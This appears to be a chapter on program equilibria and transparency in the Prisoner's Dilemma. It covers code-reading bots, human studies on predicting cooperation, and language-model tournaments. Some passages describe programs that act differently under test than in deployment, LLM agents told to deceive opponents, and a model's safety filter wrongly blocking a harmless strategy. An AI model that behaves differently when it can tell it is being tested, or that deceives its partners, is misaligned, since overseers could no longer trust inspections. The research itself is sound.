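In their model, a program receives a belief about its partner's program instead of the partner's code. A transparency map τ determines this belief. If the partner submits program π, the belief is τ(π), a probability distribution over all the available programs. If τ(π) always gives π a probability of 1, the players are transparent, as in an ordinary program game. If τ(π) is the same for every π, they are opaque.

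A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program she submits and whatever belief it may receive, she can replace it with one that meets two conditions:

- Her partner's program receives the same belief about the new program as about the old one.
- The new program takes whichever act she wants when it receives that belief about her partner.

**Theorem.** If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria in which neither player randomises are exactly the pure equilibria of the original game.

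In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. Suppose two programs cooperate with each other. If Row replaces her program with a lookalike that defects, Column's program receives the same belief as before and still cooperates, so Row gets 3 instead of 2. The original programs were therefore not in equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium under any transparency map, because neither program's action depends on the information it receives.

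Column may know a lot about Row's program and still be in this position. Suppose he can see its language, length and author. If Row could write a defecting program with the same features, he has learned nothing he can use. Similarly, in economics, an extra signal improves a contract only if it carries further information about what the worker did.

Duclaux and colleagues give testing as an example. If Column sees only how Row's program behaves on a set of test inputs, Row can submit a program that cooperates on those inputs and defects on all others. The tests deter Row from defecting only if her program can't tell the real game from a test. The programmer who ran Bobble's AI in a sandbox relied on the same condition.

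The theorem doesn't cover players who choose their programs at random. It gives a condition under which inspection is useless, but it doesn't imply that inspection helps whenever the condition fails, because a map might reveal some changes of program but not the ones that matter.

### Eight programs and three kinds of equilibrium

Duclaux and colleagues computed every equilibrium for a library of eight programs to find out how much transparency cooperation needs. Two of the programs search for proofs about their partner, four simulate it against other programs, and two ignore it.

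| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Always |
| Unconditional defector | Never |
| DUPOC | If it proves that its partner cooperates with it |
| CUPOD | Unless it proves that its partner defects against it |
| TitForTatBot | If its partner cooperates with the unconditional cooperator |
| DBot | If its partner defects against the unconditional defector |
| OBot | If its partner cooperates with both unconditional programs |
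| EBot | If its partner defects against the unconditional defector, and cooperates with either the unconditional cooperator or a program that mirrors it |

The payoffs are 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone. Players may pick their programs at random. When the programs are fully transparent, the equilibria fall into three groups.

In the full-cooperation equilibria, both players always cooperate and get 2. DUPOC is the only program that appears in all of them, and each player submits it with probability at least 1/9. For example, each might submit the unconditional cooperator with probability 2/3 and DUPOC with probability 1/3. A player who switched to the unconditional defector would get 3 against the cooperator and 0 against DUPOC, and so still average 2. If the mixture had any less DUPOC and more of the cooperator, defecting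 would average more than 2. The share of DUPOC can fall to 1/9 if TitForTatBot, which also defects against defectors, makes up another 2/9.

In this group's only equilibrium, each player submits the unconditional cooperator half the time, OBot a third and EBot a sixth. EBot exploits the unconditional cooperator and OBot exploits EBot, but two OBots defect against each other, so no program does better than the rest. Both players cooperate in 11 out of 18 meetings, and each gets an average payoff of 1.5.

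**Full defection.** Both players always defect and get 0.

The simulated populations described earlier, which started with these eight programs, all ended in the first group.

### How much transparency is enough?

Duclaux and colleagues then gave the programs only partial information about their partners. They spread each program's belief about its partner over the whole library, giving more probability to programs that resembled the partner's actual program. The behavioural signal measures resemblance by comparing how two programs act against each of the eight programs, and the syntactic signal measures it by comparing the structure of their code.

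The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the partner's program that the signal removes on average. It is 0 if the signal reveals nothing and 1 if it identifies the program. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers, so a level of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 answers.

A program also needs a rule for acting on an uncertain belief. It works out what it would do if it were certain of facing each of the eight programs, then adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least a threshold called its caution. For example, at caution 0.8, DUPOC cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least 80% to programs that provably cooperate with it. DUPOC can then be exploited, because its partner may be one of the other programs.

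The table shows the lowest level of transparency, to the nearest hundredth tested, at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. At caution 0.8 with the behavioural signal, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it, although mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The same happens at the other levels of caution. Below the threshold, the populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of the behavioural signal where they cycle among four programs and cooperate about a fifth of the time.

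The change is abrupt partly because of how the programs are designed. As transparency rises, beliefs change smoothly, but a program changes its act only when a total crosses its caution level, so the set of equilibria can change only in jumps. The change might be more gradual if programs cooperated with a probability that rose with their confidence.

At caution 1, a program requires certainty that its partner will cooperate. Any signal short of full transparency leaves some probability on every program in the library, including the unconditional defector, so DUPOC defects against everyone.

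Syntactic information supports cooperation at lower transparency than behavioural information does up to caution 0.7, and the reverse is true at 0.8 and 0.9. Two signals can remove the same amount of uncertainty and still distinguish different pairs of programs, and cooperation depends on whether a signal separates the programs a player would want to treat differently.

### How far the results depend on the library

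These thresholds come from one small library of programs. Even the behavioural signal depends on that library, because it compares programs by how they act against the other members. Duclaux and colleagues did not repeat the partial-transparency experiments with other libraries.

They did so only for full transparency, with libraries of seven, ten and twelve programs. In all three, the equilibria fell into three groups with the same rates of cooperation as before. Every simulated population again reached full cooperation with seven programs and with twelve, but not all did with the ten-program library described earlier, which adds the programs that single out DUPOC and CUPOD. DUPOC is also less special than it looks in the original library, because with twelve programs it survives alongside CIMCIC, which searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies its partner's.

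The thresholds depend more on an unanswered mathematical question about how long a proof must be to show that another program's search fails. The answer determines whether DUPOC cooperates with DBot and EBot. The results above assume that the proof is too long for DUPOC to find. If DUPOC finds it, about 96% of populations still reach full cooperation under full transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold under partial transparency. At the higher levels of caution, full cooperation can appear at low transparency, disappear as transparency rises, and return as it rises further.

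More transparency doesn't always make cooperation easier, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It helps programs detect a defection, but it also changes the beliefs they act on, and a program may respond to its new belief by defecting. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether transparency maps can be ranked in general so that the more informative one always sustains at least as much cooperation.

### Revealing information on conditions

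So far, the players have had no control over what each can see. But an agent may be able to choose what to reveal about itself, such as how strong it is or how much it wants a deal. Revealing this can prevent a damaging conflict, but the partner may use the information to demand better terms or prepare an attack.

Suppose two parties, Row and Column, dispute a territory worth 10, and a war would cost each of them 2. Column is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 20% chance. Only Column knows which. Row can make one offer, and Column goes to war if he refuses it.

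| | Column expects from war | Row expects from war |
|---|---|---|
| Column is strong | 6 | 0 |
| Column is weak | 0 | 6 |

If Row offers 6, Column accepts whether he is strong or weak, and she keeps 4. If she offers next to nothing, he accepts when he is weak, leaving her with almost 10, and fights when he is strong, leaving her with 0. She averages almost 5 this way, so she makes the low offer and they go to war half the time.

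A strong Column could avoid the war by proving his strength. But suppose he can prove it only by showing Row where his forces are, which would reduce his chance of winning to 50%. He would then expect only 3 from a war, so Row could offer him just over 3. He would do better to keep the location secret and fight, with an expected payoff of 6.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) proposed a solution for agents with readable programs, in which an agent reveals its private information only if its partner will not use it against the agent. Column's program could first read Row's to check how it would respond to evidence of Column's strength. It would then reveal that evidence only if Row's program would offer Column 8 in response. A strong Column then gets 8 instead of 6, Row gets 2 instead of 0, and they avoid the war. A weak Column still gets almost nothing.

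An ordinary promise would not be enough, because Row can't forget what she has seen. She would be like Hume's neighbour after he has been helped. A program fixed before Column reveals anything solves this assurance problem.

Without such conditions, even having the option to reveal information can hurt an agent. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies senders who may not want the receiver to know everything about them. In some equilibria, a sender who can provide evidence is worse off than one who can't. This can happen when the receiver knows that evidence was available and treats silence as a bad sign.

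Conditional disclosure requires a good deal of transparency. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that DiGiovanni and Clifton's approach requires agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical. An agent must also be able to reveal its code without revealing its secret. If Row could work out Column's strength from the program meant to protect it, Column would have revealed his strength before he could check what Row would do with that information.

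## How well people and language models predict cooperation

Whether conditional cooperation benefits an agent depends on how often agents misjudge each other. In the models described so far, this error rate is an assumption. Psychologists have been measuring the actual rate in people since the early 1990s, and computer scientists have recently begun to measure it in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These systems can read another agent's program or written policy before they act.

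### Strangers who talk before they play

Robert Frank and two psychologists, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, tested Frank's claim that a person's character is visible to others. Their 1993 paper, *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*, describes an experiment with 99 students, who met in groups of three strangers. The students learned the rules of the Prisoner's Dilemma and then talked for 30 minutes. They could promise to cooperate, but nobody would enforce the promises. Each student then played once with each of the other two, for payoffs of $3, $2, $1 or $0, and predicted what each would do. The students did not find out what the others had chosen.

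The students cooperated 74% of the time. Their predictions of cooperation were right 81% of the time, and their predictions of defection were right 57% of the time, although only 26% of the choices were defections. The students could therefore tell cooperators from defectors to some extent, but their overall accuracy was only 76%, compared with 74% for someone who always predicted cooperation.

In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar experiments and combined the results with those of Frank's team and two others. They measured accuracy by an odds ratio, the odds that a player predicts cooperation from a partner who cooperates divided by the odds that she predicts it from one who defects. Random guessing gives a ratio of 1. The table includes their reanalysis of a 2002 experiment by the economist Jeannette Brosig.

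| Experiment | Predictions | Minutes of talk | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig, pairs | 394 | 10 | 2.58 | 1.67 to 4.00 |
| First new experiment, groups of 3 or 4 | 168 | 25 | 0.90 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| Second new experiment, groups of 3 | 167 | 30 | 2.19 | 1.03 to 4.64 |
| Third new experiment, groups of 2 or 3 | 283 | 10 to 20 | 4.00 | 1.69 to 9.50 |
| All six experiments combined | 1,368 | 10 to 30 | 2.19 | 1.34 to 3.57 |

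A combined ratio of 2.19 is better than chance but modest. At that ratio, a judge who predicted cooperation from 80% of cooperators would also predict it from about 65% of defectors. The results varied a lot between experiments. Players in the first new experiment, which had the largest groups, showed no ability to predict cooperation. Sparks and colleagues left out players who openly said they would defect. Including these players would have raised the ratio, because their partners always believed them.

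In Brosig's experiment, players who already knew each other predicted every choice correctly, but there were few of them, and the ratio is still 2.34 without them. In the first new experiment, players who knew each other did no better than chance.

### What the predictions are worth

The break-even probability is 1/2 for the payoffs Frank's team used. That threshold applies to a partner who answers cooperation with cooperation. But these students chose in private, so a student who wanted only money gained a dollar by defecting, whatever she predicted. Predictions would be useful to a student who was willing to cooperate with cooperators and had to decide whom to trust.

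If she trusts everyone, she averages $1.47, since 74% of partners cooperate. If she trusts only those she expects to cooperate, and gets $1 from each of the others by mutual defection or by finding something else to do, she averages $1.50. Half an hour of conversation earns her only three cents more per game because the people she expects to defect still cooperate 43% of the time. Trusting them would earn her $0.86 on average, not much less than the $1 she gets by refusing.

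The combined odds ratio leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose 70% of people cooperate, and the judge predicts cooperation from 80% of cooperators and 65% of defectors. Of the people she expects to defect, 57% will cooperate. This is above the break-even probability, so she should trust them too. Her predictions affect what she should do only when cooperators are less common. If half of all people cooperate, those she expects to defect will defect often enough that she should refuse them, and her average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.08.

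Gauthier asks which disposition to choose. Constrained maximization is the better choice only if predictions meet a higher standard, because a defector also benefits from the judge's mistakes. The students predicted cooperation from 89% of the cooperators and 60% of the defectors. That is a ratio of 1.5, and constrained maximization needs at least 2 with these payoffs. If we treat the cooperators as constrained maximizers with these error rates, their average payoff is 1.50, compared with 1.88 for a straightforward maximizer.

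If the combined odds ratio of 2.19 is correct, being more suspicious would not help judges much. The ratio that matters to Gauthier is always lower than the odds ratio, so it would stay below 2.19 however suspicious they were. Constraint could then be the more profitable choice only if more than 84% of people were already constrained. The experiments support Frank's claim that people can detect each other's character, but strangers who meet once do not seem to detect it reliably enough to make honesty more profitable.

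### When nobody can make a promise

A player who hears a promise only has to judge whether it is sincere. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, prevented such promises by not mentioning the game until the conversation was over. They put 105 students into same-sex groups of three strangers and let them chat for ten minutes. Each student then decided, for each of the other two, whether to keep $3 or transfer it, which doubled it to $6. The possible payoffs were $9, $6, $3 and $0, three times those used by Frank's team.

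The students cooperated in 66% of their decisions. They then guessed whether the others had cooperated with them, and got 109 of 206 guesses right. Guessing at random, with the same share of cooperation guesses, would have got 108.1 right on average. Guessing cooperation every time would have got 136 right.

The students seem to have based their guesses on their own behaviour instead of their partners'. In 87% of cases, a student's guess about a partner matched the student's own choice towards that partner. The students chose before they guessed, so some who defected may have guessed that their partners would defect too in order to justify their own choice. After controlling for the guesser's own choice, Manson and colleagues found that students were more likely to expect cooperation from partners who scored higher for callousness and manipulation.

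People who watched the conversations on video did little better than chance. Viewers who learned about the game only afterwards got 228 of 409 guesses right (chance would have given about 210), and viewers who knew in advance what they would be guessing got 213 of 411 right (chance would have given about 207). The first group was more accurate about the opposite sex, but nobody had predicted this, and the second group did not show the same pattern. Crossing the arms, leaning back, and touching the hands and face predicted neither the players' choices nor anyone's guesses, although earlier research had suggested that people who were about to defect did these things more often.

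These conversations were also shorter than those in Frank's experiment, and people guessed after making their own choices, so the results don't establish that people can detect lies but not defectors. Manson and colleagues cite two experiments with unannounced games that found some accuracy. In one, strangers who had talked face to face predicted each other's choices better than strangers who had chatted online. In the other, only people who scored high on general trust were accurate. Accuracy probably falls when there are no promises to judge, but it may not always fall to chance.

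Other researchers have tested predictions made without any conversation. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, filmed students just before they played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Raters around the world guessed the students' first choices from a short video, a photograph, a gender label or no information about the player. They then saw what the players had done in the first round and guessed their second choices. The raters predicted better than chance. Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024), in *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, used only still images of players' faces. The limited role they report for facial cues is a reason not to rely on a photograph.

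One explanation for such modest results is that evolution may improve the ability to manipulate others as well as the ability to scrutinize them. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* notes that this arms race could end with neither ability gaining an advantage.

### A tournament of readable programs

In 2013, members of an online forum entered 21 programs in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. Every program played every other program once, with access to its opponent's source code and ten seconds to choose. The top three programs ignored the code and chose at random, and the winner was more likely to defect than to cooperate. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) treats this as evidence that the entrants' attempts to analyse each other's programs had failed thoroughly.

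The result was partly luck. When a participant ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores, the winner fell to third place. The new first-place program cooperated with programs that simply always cooperated. Against all others it waited nine seconds and then defected, so that a program simulating it might run out of time and lose a point. The second-place program did use its opponents' code. It was designed to mimic opponents that simulated it properly and to defect against the rest, but it never cooperated in the official tournament. Its programmer had expected it to meet many more mimics and cooperate with them.

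Hardly anyone in the tournament turned reading an opponent's code into reliable mutual cooperation, but the field was a mix of amateur programs and the time limit was short, so the result doesn't show that reading code is useless. Programs that cooperated with everyone averaged about 26 points in the reruns, compared with 37 for the leader. A successor tournament in 2014 used a repeated game and gave programs a safe way to simulate each other. It attracted 11 entries.

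### Language models that read code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict what an opponent's program will do from its code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from an established Python library. For each one, a model read the code and predicted whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the strategy to find the right answer.

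A name like "Tit for Tat" reveals the strategy, so they also tested two disguised versions of the code. In the masked version, they deleted the comments and gave the strategies meaningless names. In the obfuscated version, they replaced every name in the program, including those of variables and functions, with a random string. The table shows the accuracy of five of the twelve models. The first two reason step by step by default, and the last three were told to.

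| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The best models were almost as accurate without the names, so they were following what the code did and not just recognising famous strategies. Reasoning step by step mattered more, raising the accuracy of one small model, Mistral Small, from 40% to 80% on the original code. The models made more mistakes about strategies that used random numbers. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

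The comparison of these scores with human judgment assumes that a model misjudges cooperators and defectors equally often. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether this is true, since a model could make one kind of error much more often than the other. The last column shows how common constrained maximizers must be before constraint gives a higher expected payoff, when the possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

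| Judge | Recognises cooperators | Mistakes defectors for cooperators | Constraint pays if constrained maximizers exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Frank's experiment | 89% | 60% | Never pays |
| o4-mini, masked code | 88% | 12% | 16% |
| o4-mini, obfuscated code | 84% | 16% | 23% |

A model with these error rates would also be accurate enough for deciding whom to trust. If half of all programs cooperate, 88% of those the model classes as cooperative from masked code will cooperate, far above the break-even probability of 1/2.

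But this test requires an easier prediction than the one a conditional cooperator has to make. A program that cooperates with an unconditional cooperator may still defect against the program that is reading it. The exact-copy program would count as uncooperative in this test, even though it cooperates with its own copy. The test also doesn't measure whether a program would defect against a defector, which PrudentBot requires before cooperating.

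No one wrote the 239 strategies to deceive a language model. An opponent with something to gain might hide a defection in code that looks harmless, and the error rate could then be much higher. For ordinary strategies like these, a player could run the program for ten rounds instead of reading it, as the researchers did to find the right answers. Reading is more useful when a program takes too long to run or could detect that it is being simulated.

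### Language models that write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had two agents, both running the language model Kimi-K2, write Python programs to play a ten-round game. Each program received the other's code. The agents then saw the results and each other's programs, and wrote new ones. They did this ten times in each run, and there were ten runs for each pairing.

Each agent had one of three instructions: maximise its payoff, maximise its payoff without deceiving or exploiting the other player, or use deception where it helped. The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for collecting a coin of her own colour and loses two if the other player takes one of hers. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

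All three types of agent generally did best when they played with cooperative agents. The other two types exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, because the cooperative agents wrote defences into their programs. Only the deceptive agents used feints with any frequency, and they did not do much better than their opponents. These descriptions of the programs come from another language model, GPT-4o, which judged what each program was meant to do.

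The agents' programs relied most on the other program's code in the first attempt, and far less after that. The agents still responded to each other, but did so when rewriting their programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their programs became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat, which needs only the other player's past moves. In the Coin Game, the programs grew more complicated because they had to plan movements on the grid. One deceptive agent wrote a program that tried out each of its possible moves against a simulated reply.

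The researchers also calculated which agents would take over a population in which higher earners spread. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers replaced both other types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, and the starting mixture determined which one resulted.

These experiments provide limited evidence about inspection because the programs played for ten rounds and the agents could revise them, so defections could be punished after they happened. Agents who meet once have no past moves to respond to and would have to rely on each other's code. The population results also come from only one language model and three sets of instructions.

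### Strategies written in ordinary language

Most agents, including companies and governments, have no source code to show, but they may have a written policy, or others may be able to describe how they decide. Glass designed a game in which each player's strategy is a short document in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, has an endowment of 60 and can share it equally with the other, the recipient, or take it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies for this recipient.

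Glass assumes that an amount v is worth ln(1 + v), so each additional unit is worth less than the last. Sharing gives each player 3.43, while taking gives the dictator 4.11 and the recipient nothing. Each pair of strategies plays twice, with the roles reversed in the second round. The total payoffs from the two rounds form a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 7.55, R = 6.87, P = 4.11 and S = 3.43.

With these payoffs, a dictator who shares gives up only 0.68 and provides the recipient with 3.43, about five times as much. The break-even probability is 0.68/3.43, or about 20%, compared with 50% in the game used so far. An agent can therefore reasonably trust partners about whom it has serious doubts.

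Glass entered nine strategies, each of which also played against itself. Each strategy played nine rounds in each role, and the table shows how often it shared and how often it received a share.

| Strategy | Shares with | Shares given | Shares received | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators who are not too generous to others | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
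| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Anyone who follows norms of reciprocal cooperation | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | Anyone who seems cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Anyone whose copies would cooperate with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Anyone whose decisions depend on the recipient | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
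| Generous | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

All seven conditional strategies scored higher than both unconditional strategies. They all took from Selfish, which received a share only from Generous. Only the top three shared with anyone without ever being exploited. The other four sometimes shared with a strategy that took from them. Sharing based on what a partner would do to you is safer than sharing based on whether the partner seems cooperative. Anti-exploiter, for example, shared with Cooperation coalition because it seemed cooperative, but Cooperation coalition punished Anti-exploiter for being too generous to others.

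The top three strategies are also the only ones that no other strategy in the tournament weakly dominates. One strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. This result depends on which strategies took part. For example, adding a strategy that punished only Mirror could change the ranking.

### Quarrels between cooperators

The conditional strategies differed in how they treated Generous. Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator and Intelligence took from it, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would. Chivalry, which resembles the punishers that Philipps considered, shared with Generous and took from those three.

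Chivalry's punishment is severe under Glass's payoffs. A strategy gains 0.68 each time it takes from an unconditional sharer and loses 3.43 each time a protector refuses to share with it, so exploitation yields a net gain only if unconditional sharers outnumber protectors by more than five to one. But Chivalry and Cooperation coalition also take from each other, although both would share with ordinary cooperators and punish defectors. They do this even when they read each other correctly, because they disagree about how to treat a third agent.

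In Glass's population model, about 80% of 2,000 random starting mixtures ended with Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator in equal proportions, and almost no unconditional sharers. The other 20% ended with Mirror, Chivalry and three other strategies, including Generous, which survived because Chivalry protected it. Nearly everyone shared in both cases, so the agents lost far more by fighting over the norm than either side could gain by winning.

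### When readers disagree

Glass repeated all 81 decisions with two other language models. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decision in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78, and they agreed with each other in 76. The five disagreements among the three models were all about how to classify a strategy, such as whether Intelligence follows a norm of reciprocal cooperation if it shares with anyone whose decisions depend on the recipient. Claude Fable 5's safety filters blocked eight rounds because they misclassified Chivalry's harmless document as a cybersecurity risk, so an older model decided those rounds.

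A language model can recognise a cooperative strategy without a proof, but it may misread the strategy. A strategy loses 0.68 when it wrongly shares and 3.43 each time others mistake it for a defector. Its author therefore has more to gain from making the strategy clear than from making its judgments of others slightly more accurate.

The outcome also depends on the language model when Mirror meets its copy, since two imitators could both share or both take. This model had both copies share, but another could have both take without breaking Mirror's rule. Chivalry avoids the problem because its decision depends on how the partner would treat an unconditional sharer, whose own decision doesn't depend on anyone else.

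Agreement between models doesn't show that their predictions are accurate. Here the language model's reading determines what the dictator does, so there is no separate behaviour to check the reading against. In the test of 239 programs, the researchers could check the models' predictions by running the programs. If all three language models misunderstood a company's policy in the same way, they would agree perfectly and still fail to predict what the company would do.

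The models in Glass's tournament also had no part in choosing the strategies they applied. Glass reports that Tewolde and colleagues (2026) let language models choose their own moves in social dilemmas, and found that models with stronger reasoning defected more readily in one-shot games. Tewolde and colleagues tested repeated play, reputation, outside mediators and binding contracts as remedies. Glass suggests that the same models would cooperate conditionally if they could read each other's policies. His tournament makes this plausible but doesn't test it, because no model had to decide whether to submit Mirror or Selfish.

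Glass also gave players no chance to depart from their documents, because the language model carried out whatever each text implied. This solved the assurance problem. A company that publishes a policy of sharing with cooperators, however, can still take the money after its partner has shared, and even a reader who fully understands the policy cannot tell from it whether the company will do so.
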